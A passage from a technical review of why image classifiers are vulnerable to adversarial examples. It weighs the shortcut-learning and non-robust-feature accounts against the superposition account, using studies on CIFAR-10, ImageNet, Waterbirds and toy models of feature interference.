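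The argument has two weak points. First, style is correlated with the label only to the extent that the image leaves its content in doubt, because style adds no information about the label once the content is certain. People have no doubt about the content of most images that attackers perturb. Second, style is defined so broadly that the argument is largely circular. Any perturbation that leaves the true label unchanged must act on something other than content, which the definition counts as style. The definition would cover even the perturbations that Nakkiran designed to fool one network without affecting others.

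The experiments do not settle the matter either. The team added a term to adversarial training and tested it on CIFAR-10 with a maximum change of 8/255. A ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD rose from 51.9% to 54.4%, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 83.6% to 80.4%. The added term trains a second classifier to predict the label from an estimate of the style, on both clean and attacked images. This makes the link between style and label more stable under attack but doesn't stop the network from using style. *CausAdv* (2024) similarly says that the work analyses the role of spurious correlations more than it eliminates them.

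### Why adversarial training can favour a visible shortcut

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that networks often rely more on spurious correlations after becoming adversarially robust. If these correlations caused adversarial weakness, robust networks should rely on them less. The researchers explain the increase with a linear model that predicts a number $Y$ from normally distributed features. Only the core features and some noise determine $Y$, but the spurious features are correlated with the core features.

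For weights $\theta$ and a budget $\varepsilon$, the worst squared error an attacker can cause on one example is

$$\left(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2 .$$

Averaged over the data, this becomes

$$\left(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\right)\sigma_\theta^2+\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the ordinary expected squared error. Ordinary training minimises $\sigma_\theta^2$ alone, and the best weights then ignore the spurious features. The attack adds a penalty on the size of the weights, and the norm $q$ of that penalty depends on the norm $p$ of the attack through $1/p+1/q=1$.

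To see what the penalty does, suppose there is one core feature, which equals $Y$, and one shortcut, which equals either $Y$ or $3Y$ in the training data. Each row of the table gives weights that predict $Y$ perfectly on ordinary inputs, followed by the error an attacker can add per unit of budget.

| Weights on core feature and shortcut | Size of shortcut | Sum of changes limited | Euclidean length limited | Largest change limited |
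|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | either | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | same as core | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0 and 1/3 | three times core | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If the attack is limited in Euclidean norm, spreading the weight over both features helps because the attacker has to divide the change between them. If the limit is on the largest change to any one feature, the attacker can change both by the full amount, so spreading the weight doesn't help. But if the shortcut is three times as large, the model can give it a small weight, and a change of fixed size then has less effect.

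Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. Under the first two kinds of attack, the models put more weight on the spurious features as the attack budget grew. Under an attack limited by the largest change, they did so only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones. When the team disrupted the spurious correlations, models that used all the features did worse than models restricted to the core ones.

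The model assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. The paper acknowledges that this assumption fits a background better than it fits the colour of an object. The model also describes the ideal solution for unlimited data, not what training finds from a limited sample.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, show that adversarial perturbations can also reduce reliance on a shortcut. They fitted a linear classifier to data with a core feature and a spurious one, perturbed the data to make that classifier fail, and fitted a second classifier to the perturbed data. They compared the two classifiers on test data where the spurious feature carried no information.

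The outcome depended on how strongly the shortcut correlated with the label and on separability, the distance between the two classes along a feature relative to that feature's noise. When the correlation was strong and the shortcut was the more separable feature, the second classifier did worse under both Euclidean and largest-change perturbations. Largest-change perturbations could improve it when the correlation was moderate, or when it was strong but the core feature was more separable. This is probably because a change of fixed size removes a larger share of the signal from a feature whose classes lie close together. Standard adversarial training gave matching results, but all the experiments used two-dimensional synthetic data because separability is hard to measure in real images.

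### Backgrounds in robust networks

Moayeri and colleagues compared ordinary networks with 20 ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet. Ten of the ResNets were trained against perturbations limited in Euclidean size, and ten against perturbations limited in their largest change to any pixel value. They tested both groups on two photo datasets that place objects on new backgrounds. On ImageNet-9, they measured how much accuracy a network lost when the new background came from a random image instead of another image of the same class. On Waterbirds, they retrained only the last layer and compared accuracy for birds on their usual background with accuracy for birds in the wrong habitat.

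| Networks with a larger accuracy gap than the ordinary one | Trained with Euclidean budgets | Trained with largest-change budgets |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The ResNet-50 adversarially trained with the largest Euclidean perturbation budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy on ImageNet-9 when the backgrounds were random, compared with 9.7% for the normally trained ResNet-50.

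Robust networks are less accurate on clean images. That same ResNet-50 scored 56.1% on ImageNet, against 75.8% for the standard version, so it might depend on backgrounds because it recognises objects less well, and not because backgrounds are harder to attack. But the effect was stronger with Euclidean budgets, as the linear model predicts, and lower accuracy alone would not explain this difference because the two groups of robust networks had similar accuracy on clean images.

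The team also measured sensitivity directly by adding noise to the object or to the rest of the picture. Larger Euclidean budgets made networks less sensitive to the object relative to the background. Larger largest-change budgets had the same effect on a dataset with ten broad classes, but not consistently on one with a thousand classes. The team suggests that background cues have a smaller scale when there are many similar classes, though they did not measure that scale. In a few wider networks with largest-change budgets, background reliance fell. Their theory doesn't explain this, but Wang and colleagues' analysis shows how it could happen.

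Two further test sets separate the effects of broken correlations from those of general damage to the image. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects with unusual backgrounds, angles and positions. Relative to their ordinary accuracy, robust networks did worse on ObjectNet than standard ones. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar corruptions but leaves the backgrounds in place. On that test set, accuracy as a proportion of ordinary accuracy was about the same for all the networks.

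The ImageNet-C result also weakens an argument for calling non-robust features shortcuts. Mouton and colleagues found that robust networks for medical images resist corruption, but this may not hold for photographs in general.

### A shortcut that protects a network

Moayeri and colleagues also planted a colour shortcut in CIFAR-10. On a scale from 0 to 1, they added 0.25 to the red channel of most images from five of the classes and to the green channel of most images from the other five. The remaining images received the opposite colour. They then trained ResNet-18s in the ordinary way and attacked them on test images with the same correlation between colour and class.

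Accuracy under attack rose with the strength of the correlation between colour and class. The accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. The colour cue narrows the choice from ten classes to five, and an attacker with a budget of, for example, 8/255 (about 0.03) cannot reverse a colour shift of 0.25. Colour is a robustly useful feature here, in Ilyas and colleagues' terms, even though it has nothing to do with what the images show.

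Natural backgrounds gave the same result. Compared with networks fine-tuned and tested on random backgrounds, networks fine-tuned on ImageNet-9 pictures whose backgrounds matched the class usually gained more accuracy under attack than on clean images.

These results refute the general claim that relying on a shortcut makes a network easier to fool with small changes, but not the narrower claim about faint patterns. Moayeri and colleagues accept that the image backgrounds they studied may differ from the spurious features that earlier researchers blamed. Adversarial training appears to replace cues that a small perturbation can reverse with cues that it can't, some of which are visible shortcuts.

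Larger and more realistic changes to images may reduce reliance on visible shortcuts more than adversarial perturbations do. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) adapts the relabelling experiment to use plausible counterfactuals, which are images altered to change a classifier's answer while still resembling real data. On Waterbirds, networks trained on these images beat ordinarily trained networks by 12% in accuracy on the worst group of images, and training on adversarial perturbations reduced the spurious correlation much less.

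### Networks that ignore changes they should notice

A network can also fail by giving the same answer when the true label has changed. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* calls the resulting inputs invariance-based adversarial examples. If $D$ is the classifier and $o$ gives the label a person would choose, the two kinds of failure are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{too sensitive:}\quad & D(x^*)\neq D(x), & o(x^*)=o(x),\\
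\text{too invariant:}\quad & D(x^*)=D(x), & o(x^*)\neq o(x).
\end{aligned}$$

To find such inputs, the researchers built a network that keeps all the information in an image and can run backwards. Part of its last layer holds the class scores, and the rest holds everything the classifier ignores. They combined the scores from one ImageNet picture with the ignored information from another, then ran the network backwards to make an image. The result looked like the second picture but received exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. A gradient-based version of the attack produced similar failures in an ordinary ResNet-152.

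"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes networks' insensitivity to relevant changes in an image partly to the training loss, which rewards using enough information to predict the label but not using all the relevant information. This insensitivity is the counterpart of shortcut reliance, since a network that can predict the label from a few cues need not respond to the rest of the object. But exploiting it takes a large change to the image, so it doesn't explain why tiny changes can fool a network.

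Robustness to small changes can make excessive invariance worse. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, start with the extreme case of a classifier that gives the same answer whatever the input, so even a meaningful change cannot alter its output. A more realistic example is a classifier for handwritten digits that first turns every pixel black or white. This removes most small changes, but it also removes a grey stroke that would turn a 1 into a 4 for a human reader.

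Pixel distance doesn't match difference in meaning. In one example, noise with a Euclidean length of 24.3 is almost invisible in a picture of a tennis ball, while a change of length 23.2 removes the ball and leaves a strawberry. Training a network to keep its answer under every change up to length 24.3 therefore also trains it to keep answering "tennis ball" when only the strawberry is left.

Jacobsen and colleagues tested this on MNIST by moving test digits towards the closest training digits of another class and asking 40 people to label the results. When the attack minimised the number of changed pixels, it altered about 26 on average, and people saw a different digit in 55% of cases. When the attack could change every pixel by up to 0.3, people saw a different digit in 21% of cases. The team then checked how often various networks agreed with the new human labels.

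The results support the claim less strongly than the theory does. On images with a few changed pixels, an undefended network agreed with people 54% of the time, while a network designed to withstand such changes agreed only 38% of the time. However, another defended network reached 58%, and the test included only about 55 such images. On images with small changes everywhere, the undefended network and almost all the others got every image wrong, so this part of the test shows no harm from robustness. The risk also depends on the size of the changes allowed. A change of 0.3 per pixel can turn one digit into another, but the usual limit for CIFAR-10 is about a tenth of that.

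### Errors are never far away in many dimensions

Several explanations of adversarial examples, including superposition, require no misleading cue. One is based on geometry. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018) studies the task of telling apart points on two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. Distance from the centre determines the class exactly, and the points cover each sphere evenly, so the data contain no shortcut.

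In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies near any given equator. A small set of errors therefore has most of the sphere within a short distance. If a classifier gets a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt d},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In 500 dimensions this is 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, and still only 0.23 for one error in ten million, although two random points on the sphere are about 1.4 apart. The best evidence is that the networks Gilmer and colleagues trained made no mistakes on millions of random test points, yet attacks still found errors close by.

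Contrary to this account, robustness depends on which features a network uses, not just on its error rate. A network trained on the dataset that Ilyas and colleagues built from a robust network made about three times as many errors on clean images as an ordinary network, but withstood small attacks far better. In this case, the features mattered more than the error rate. Geometry may still limit how robust an imperfect classifier can be, but ordinary networks for photographs seem to fall well short of that limit.

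### Too little data to learn a robust rule

Schmidt and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), propose that a robust rule may exist but take more examples to learn. For example, data might have 10,000 features, each with a mean of $+1$ or $-1$ that flips with the class, and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A classifier that knew these means would be almost perfect, even if an attacker could change every feature by 0.25.

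Now suppose that the classifier has seen one training example and uses it, multiplied by its label, as its weights. Most of each weight is noise, but the noise largely cancels out across 10,000 features, and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time on new examples. But the attacker can push every feature against its weight, including the noise in it, which reduces accuracy to roughly half. If the weights are the average of five examples, accuracy under the same attack rises above 99.9%. Schmidt and colleagues prove that for this kind of data, one example can be enough for ordinary accuracy, while the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly as the square root of the number of features.

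More data from the same source should therefore make adversarially trained networks more robust. The shortcut account gives no particular reason to expect this, because a shortcut predicts the label just as well in a larger sample with the same correlations. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 images to CIFAR-10, labelled by another network, and beat the best earlier accuracy under attack by more than five percentage points. Overfitting also suggests that the amount of data matters. When Zhang, Gong and colleagues continued standard adversarial training for 200 passes through the data, accuracy on attacked test images fell from a peak of 51.9% to about 44%. In such robust overfitting, accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images falls.

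Both results concern adversarial training, so they explain why defences achieve less than they could, but not why ordinary networks have almost no robustness even after training on more than a million ImageNet pictures. More data would not fix every weakness either. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* reports a network that classified points on two 100-dimensional spheres perfectly but could not detect when some points were moved from one sphere to the other. The paper attributes this failure to invariance rather than a lack of training data.

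### Directions in which the data do not vary

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed the dimpled manifold model in 2021. It assumes that natural images lie on a low-dimensional surface (a manifold) within the space of all possible pixel values. In their model, the network's decision boundary moves close to this surface early in training, then bends slightly to one side or the other around the training images, forming shallow dimples. The boundary therefore runs almost parallel to the surface, and a short step off the surface is enough to cross the boundary.

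A linear model shows why training might leave a model sensitive to such directions. Suppose 900 of its inputs are zero in every training example. The gradient for a weight is proportional to its input, so these 900 weights keep their random starting values. If each has a size of 0.1, the vector of these weights has length 3, and a perturbation of length 1/3 along it changes the output by 1. The model learned nothing about these inputs, so its sensitivity to them does not come from a shortcut.

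Shamir and colleagues approximated the image surface with autoencoders, networks that compress images and reconstruct them. They found that perturbations off the surface could be much shorter than perturbations along it, which is the main evidence for their model. Under this model, robustness may also improve without any change to the cues in the data. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved this for two-layer ReLU networks trained on data from a low-dimensional flat subspace. Ordinary training leaves these networks vulnerable to perturbations in directions in which the data does not vary, but smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights can make them more robust to these perturbations.

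The relabelling experiment is harder to reconcile with this explanation. If perturbations used only directions in which natural images never vary, a network trained on the perturbed images would learn nothing useful for unaltered ones. But even the network trained with fixed targets did far better than chance. Real images lie near a surface, not exactly on it, so faint predictive patterns may exist in directions where images vary only slightly. The explanation fits Nakkiran's perturbations better, because networks start from different random weights, and an attack that exploits one network's weights would rarely fool another.

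## How storing many features in few dimensions may cause both problems

How a network stores its features may help explain both problems, although none of the explanations so far depends on it. People call a network a black box because its hidden layers, where it stores these features, are hard to interpret. Some researchers also think that packing too many features into a layer makes a network easy to fool.

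### Where a shortcut sits in a network

Tsoy and Konstantinov measured how much each part of a network contributes to a shortcut. They used Waterbirds, CelebA and a version of CIFAR-10 in which they blended a handwritten digit into the corner of each photograph. The digit matched the photograph's class in almost every training image. They divided each of four kinds of image network into six blocks, the last of which is the linear layer that turns features into class scores.

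They then trained networks whose early and late blocks learned from different data. Let $E(a,b)$ be the error rate on clean test images when the early blocks train on data $a$ and the later blocks on data $b$. The letter $s$ stands for skewed data, which contain the shortcut, and $c$ for clean data. The early blocks can do two kinds of harm:

$$\text{encoding} = E(s,s)-E(c,s), \qquad \text{forgetting} = E(s,c)-E(c,c).$$

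Encoding is the extra error caused by the early blocks making the shortcut easy for the later blocks to use. Forgetting is the extra error that remains when the later blocks train on clean data, because the early blocks have lost information about core features. Moving the boundary between early and later blocks one block at a time shows how much error each block adds.

Training on the skewed photographs raised a ResNet-18's error from 4.3% to 25.3%. The table divides that increase among the blocks.

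| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encoding | 2.4% | 10.5% | 26.1% | 45.6% | 15.7% | 0.1% |
| Share of forgetting | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 19.3% | 76.1% |

No single block of the ResNet-18 accounts for the shortcut, and the blocks interact. The error hardly rose when any one block trained on skewed data and the rest trained on clean data.

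When the shortcut was nearly always present in training, the final layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting in every network and dataset. Most of the information about core features was therefore still present just below the final layer, which did not use it. In the ResNet-18, training only the final layer on clean data removed about three quarters of the extra error. However, these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so some of the core features may have survived from pretraining.

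Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode spurious features and deeper layers mostly forget core ones. This pattern holds better for simple visual cues than for abstract ones. In the CelebA task, where a person's sex predicts their hair colour, the fifth of the six blocks did about 60% of the encoding.

A network can therefore represent both a shortcut and the core features it underuses. It needs room for these features and everything else it has learned.

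### Superposition and interference

Researchers often model a layer's activations as a sum of features, each with its own direction. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$, of length 1, and is active with strength $a_i$, the layer holds $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$. A later layer can read feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto $v_j$:

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The first term is the correct value. The second is interference from other active features whose directions overlap with $v_j$. Interference disappears if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a layer with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ such directions. The number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $d$, so a layer can store many more features if the network still works with some interference, and storing them this way is called superposition.

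Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn to do this. Their network compresses a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and tries to reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Each column $W_i$ is the direction of one feature. The researchers control sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero in a given input, and importance, the weight $I_i$ of a feature's error in the loss. Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

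$$\sum_i I_i\left(1-\|W_i\|^2\right)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2 .$$

The first sum favours representing each feature, and the second penalises overlap. In this linear case, storing more features than dimensions never reduces the loss. The ReLU changes the balance by setting negative values to zero. When only one feature is active, negative interference therefore adds nothing to the loss, and a small negative bias can remove weak positive interference too.

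Elhage and colleagues trained such a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while non-neighbouring directions overlap by −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the five readouts are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The bias and the ReLU can set the last four to zero. But if features 1 and 3 are both fully active, their readouts are both 0.19, while the readout for feature 2, which is absent, is 0.62. Features are rarely active together in sparse data. If each is active 10% of the time, two or more are active together in only 8% of inputs.

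The pentagon also shows how superposition makes a network hard to interpret in one of the three senses described earlier. Suppose the layer's first neuron lies along the direction of feature 1. Its activation rises when feature 1, 2 or 5 is active and falls when feature 3 or 4 is active. Someone watching only this neuron could not tell which feature had changed its activation. The network is supposed to represent all five features, so shortcuts do not cause this ambiguity.

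How a network stores features also depends on which ones occur together. In these toy networks, features that were always active together ended up at right angles when there was room and side by side when there was less. With less room still, the network merged them into a single direction representing their sum. A shortcut and its core feature also occur together in most training examples, so a network with too little room might store "cow on grass" as one feature. Elhage and colleagues didn't test this. In the networks that Tsoy and Konstantinov trained, the two kinds of feature were separate enough for a retrained final layer to rely much less on the shortcut.

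### How interference helps an attacker

On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once, so they interfere little with each other. An attacker can change many features slightly, in directions chosen so that their effects on one readout add up. Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition increased, their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks. More training data would not necessarily help, because superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data.

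In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues derived the best attack on a simple classifier. Each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the true label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network compresses this list and computes a score for each class. The researchers can recalculate the true label after an attack, which avoids the label ambiguity in Tsipras and colleagues' weak-cue task.

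In the trained networks, each class had nearly the same direction for storing its evidence and for reading it out. If the attacker can make a change of fixed Euclidean length, the best way to raise a new class's score relative to the old one's is to change the evidence for each class $i$ in proportion to

$$\delta_i \propto v_i\cdot(v_{\text{new}}-v_{\text{old}}).$$

If five classes are arranged as a regular pentagon, an attack from class 1 to class 2 produces relative changes in evidence of −0.69 for class 1, 0.69 for class 2, 1.12 for class 3, zero for class 4 and −1.12 for class 5. The attack changes the evidence for the unrelated classes 3 and 5 more than the evidence for the two classes it is meant to swap. This happens because the direction from $v_1$ to $v_2$ is 18 degrees away from the direction of class 3 but 54 degrees away from that of class 2.

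A small numerical case shows the effect.

| Class | Evidence before | Change | Evidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.06 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.60 | +0.06 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.10 | +0.09 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.01 |

This change, which has a length of 0.15, makes the network score class 2 slightly higher than class 1, even though class 1 still has by far the most evidence. With five dimensions and no overlap, the attacker would have to raise the evidence for class 2 to the level of class 1, which would take a change of length 0.28. Any change that flipped the network's answer would then also change the true label.

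PGD attacks on the trained networks closely matched the direction given by the formula. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. This is weak evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability. In a linear network, the gradient of the difference between two scores is exactly the formula's direction, so a gradient attack should follow it whether or not the class directions overlap.

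Varying the amount of compression gives better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks produced an adversarial example. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for 20. Adding classes also tends to bring the two largest totals closer together, which may explain part of the decline.

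Superposition might also explain why attacks made for one network fool another. Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starts and varied how evidence for different classes occurred together. Attacks transferred 5% of the time when classes were independent, 33% when classes came in pairs that appeared together, and 98% when each class tended to appear with its neighbours in a fixed cycle. The stronger correlations forced different networks into nearly the same arrangement of directions, apart from a rotation, and a rotation doesn't change which attack is best.

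Ilyas and colleagues instead attribute transfer to the predictive features that separate networks learn from the same data. The toy results show that shared interference alone is enough to cause transfer. They also suggest a possible source for the perturbations that Nakkiran designed to fool only one network. If the data do not determine how features are arranged, each network will have its own pattern of interference.

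### Tests on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues looked for the same effect in photographs using vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they estimated how much the perturbation raised the score of every class and compared the result with the pattern expected from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original and target classes because those scores must change in the expected way for the attack to work.

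The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with a maximum change of 2/255.

| Width of the narrow layer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the predicted pattern | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy on attacked images | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

The correlations show that interference affects what an attack does to other classes, and the same trend appeared in a ResNet-50 and a third architecture. Some of the correlation is unavoidable when the layer is very narrow. With two dimensions, two numbers determine all ten class scores, so almost any push towards the target class must change the other scores in a similar pattern.

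The last row is a bigger problem for the superposition account, because widening the layer from two to ten dimensions reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12 but hardly improved accuracy under attack. Accuracy on noisy and blurred images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% over the same range, so Stevinson and colleagues argue that low capacity alone does not explain the vulnerability. But the figures also imply that overlap between class directions in the final layer is not the main reason these networks are easy to fool. Interference in earlier layers might be, but measuring it would require finding the features in those layers first.

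Networks without a deliberately narrow layer can also end up using few dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As they raised the penalty from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions that captured 95% of the variation in the final layer fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The effect was weak at 0.1, the penalty they used in their other image experiments.

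The shared arrangement of classes may also depend on the networks' mistakes. When training started from a network pretrained on millions of other images, the resulting network classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. Its class directions were evenly spaced, and their order varied at random between runs. Similar classes seem to end up in similar places mainly when the network confuses them, so transfer between highly accurate networks may need another explanation.

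Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. An attack uses whichever weakness takes the smallest perturbation, and they expect superposition to matter most where capacity is scarce. They disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about what makes a feature fragile. In their account, a feature that is brittle in one network can be robust in another that stores it at right angles to the directions that determine the answer.

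### Superposition in robust networks

Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggesting that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 versions of Elhage and colleagues' toy network, each storing 100 features in 20 dimensions, and varied how often features were active. Networks with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs.

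They also tested the reverse direction and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much average interference as the robust one. Some robust networks withstood attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of features probably affects robustness as well as their number.

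Researchers can't directly count the features in a network that classifies photographs, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few features in a large dictionary. Gorton and Lewis reasoned that if an autoencoder can use only a fixed number of features, its error should be larger for layers that hold more features in superposition. They compared versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with different limits on perturbation size. The autoencoders' error was smaller for more robust networks.

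Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of any other change that would lower the error. But adversarial training might lower it by making the activations vary mostly along a few directions. An autoencoder could then reproduce them more accurately even if the features had always been at right angles. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations, which removes differences in scale but not this concentration.

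Their description of the network also contains a discrepancy. They list its four stages as having 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions, which are the widths of a ResNet-50. A ResNet-18 has stages of 64, 128, 256 and 512, and Stevinson and colleagues likewise give 512 for its last representation. Either the description is wrong or the experiment used a different network. The comparison between ordinary and robust versions could be sound either way, but it's unclear how crowded the layers were.

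If attacks work through interference, attacked images should activate more features than clean ones. In the last stage, the autoencoder used an average of 126 features for a clean image and 351 for an image attacked with PGD. For a simpler attack that takes a single gradient step, it used 128. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack with many steps, such as PGD, exploits accumulated interference better. Alternatively, PGD may push the activations to unusual extremes because it keeps raising the loss long after the answer has changed. Comparing only perturbations that were just large enough to change the answer would help to separate the two explanations.

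A preliminary test by Stevinson and colleagues indicates that attacks act through the features that autoencoders find. They took successfully attacked images and replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. If the attack had depended on fine detail that the autoencoder discards, the network should have recovered. It classified only 1% to 2% of the images correctly when they did this in the earlier layers they tested, and 11% in the last one. This result fits both the superposition account and the account based on non-robust features, since the autoencoder's dictionary may contain such features.

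### Which features adversarial training removes

Elimadi tries to join the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training removes a network's non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces superposition. The main evidence is the simulation described earlier, in which adversarial training removed exactly the weak features.

The size of the attack makes this result almost inevitable. The budget was 10% of the average length of an input, and nearly all of that length comes from the strong features. Elimadi's published code for generating the data implies a budget between about 0.9 and 1.4. A weak feature is never larger than 0.2, while an active strong feature is at least 4.7. An attacker could therefore erase or create roughly 20 to 45 weak features at once but could not remove one strong feature. This leaves the values of the weak features of little use to the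 network, so training strongly favors dropping them.

An earlier experiment in the same paper is more informative. All 100 features were equally strong and equally frequent, yet adversarially trained networks dropped more of them than ordinary networks. These data contain no separate group of non-robust features, so losing such a group can't explain the reduction in superposition. A more likely reason is that an attacker can exploit every overlap between stored features, so storing each extra feature does more harm. Elimadi attributes the effect to distinct classes of feature, although this dataset has none, and reports the effect only for the range of sparsity where it appears consistently.

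Elimadi also found that the dropped features had more harmful interference than the retained ones. But Elimadi counted a feature as dropped if its direction had a length below 0.01, and rescaled the directions before measuring how much they overlapped. The measurement therefore exaggerates overlaps that hardly affect the network.

These experiments therefore don't show that superposition usually falls because networks lose non-robust features. To test the proposed chain, researchers would need to find the features a real network loses in adversarial training and check separately whether those features predict the label and whether a small perturbation can reverse them.

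### Disordered representations behind correct answers

Superposition is fairly orderly because each feature has one direction, and someone who knew all the directions could recover most of the features. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) hypothesises that ordinary training produces a less orderly result, called a fractured entangled representation.

A representation is fractured when the network divides what should be one piece of information among separate, redundant functions. It is entangled when functions that should be independent affect one another. For example, a network that labels every photograph correctly might still have one mechanism for recognising cows on grass and another for cows on sand, with the second also affecting how it recognises camels.

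*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the problem in terms of interventions. Two networks can give the same outputs on all observed data but respond differently when someone changes one of the underlying factors. Ordinary accuracy tests can't distinguish them. The cow example suggests that some out-of-distribution tests might not either, because a patchwork of special cases can cover both the training and test conditions.

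This challenges the third link of the joint claim. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by behaviour, so a network that passes every relevant out-of-distribution test has found an intended solution, even if its internal representations are messy. If the hypothesis of Kumar and colleagues is right, removing shortcuts would not necessarily make a network interpretable, and sparse autoencoders would also be limited in what they can do. An autoencoder can separate features that share dimensions, but if the network never formed a single feature for "cow", the autoencoder's dictionary may contain only pieces of that concept.

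Under this hypothesis, disorder could make a network either harder or easier to fool. If the network has redundant copies of a mechanism, it might still give the correct answer when an attacker disrupts only one of them. Entanglement, however, might give the attacker more ways to affect the answer.

### Whether superposition replaces the shortcut account

The pentagon network shows that superposition causes some opacity that shortcuts do not explain. Removing shortcuts would therefore not be enough to give every neuron a single meaning. Shortcuts may still contribute to opacity indirectly by adding to the features a layer has to store.

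Compression and shortcut learning can each make a model vulnerable to adversarial attack without the other, so neither is a general explanation. In Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic task, every piece of evidence is legitimate, and compression alone makes the network vulnerable. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, an attacker can defeat a linear classifier by reversing thousands of weak cues, even though the classifier has no hidden layer in which to compress anything.

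The two accounts compete to explain the same networks. Ilyas and colleagues treat robustness as a property of a feature, given the data and how much the attacker can change the input. If they are right, a network that relied on the same non-robust features but stored them at right angles would still be easy to fool. On the superposition account, it should be much more robust. In the closest available test on photographs, widening the final layer greatly reduced overlap but barely improved robustness. This result favours Ilyas and colleagues, though the test did not control superposition in the earlier layers. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they have no method for controlling superposition in real networks.

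Other results distinguish less clearly between the accounts. Gorton and Lewis argue that networks can learn from relabelled adversarial images because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. The disagreement is also partly about what "feature" means. Elhage and colleagues define a feature roughly as a property that a large enough network would reliably have a dedicated neuron for. Ilyas and colleagues count any function of the input as a feature, so an interference pattern that happened to predict the label would itself be a non-robust feature.

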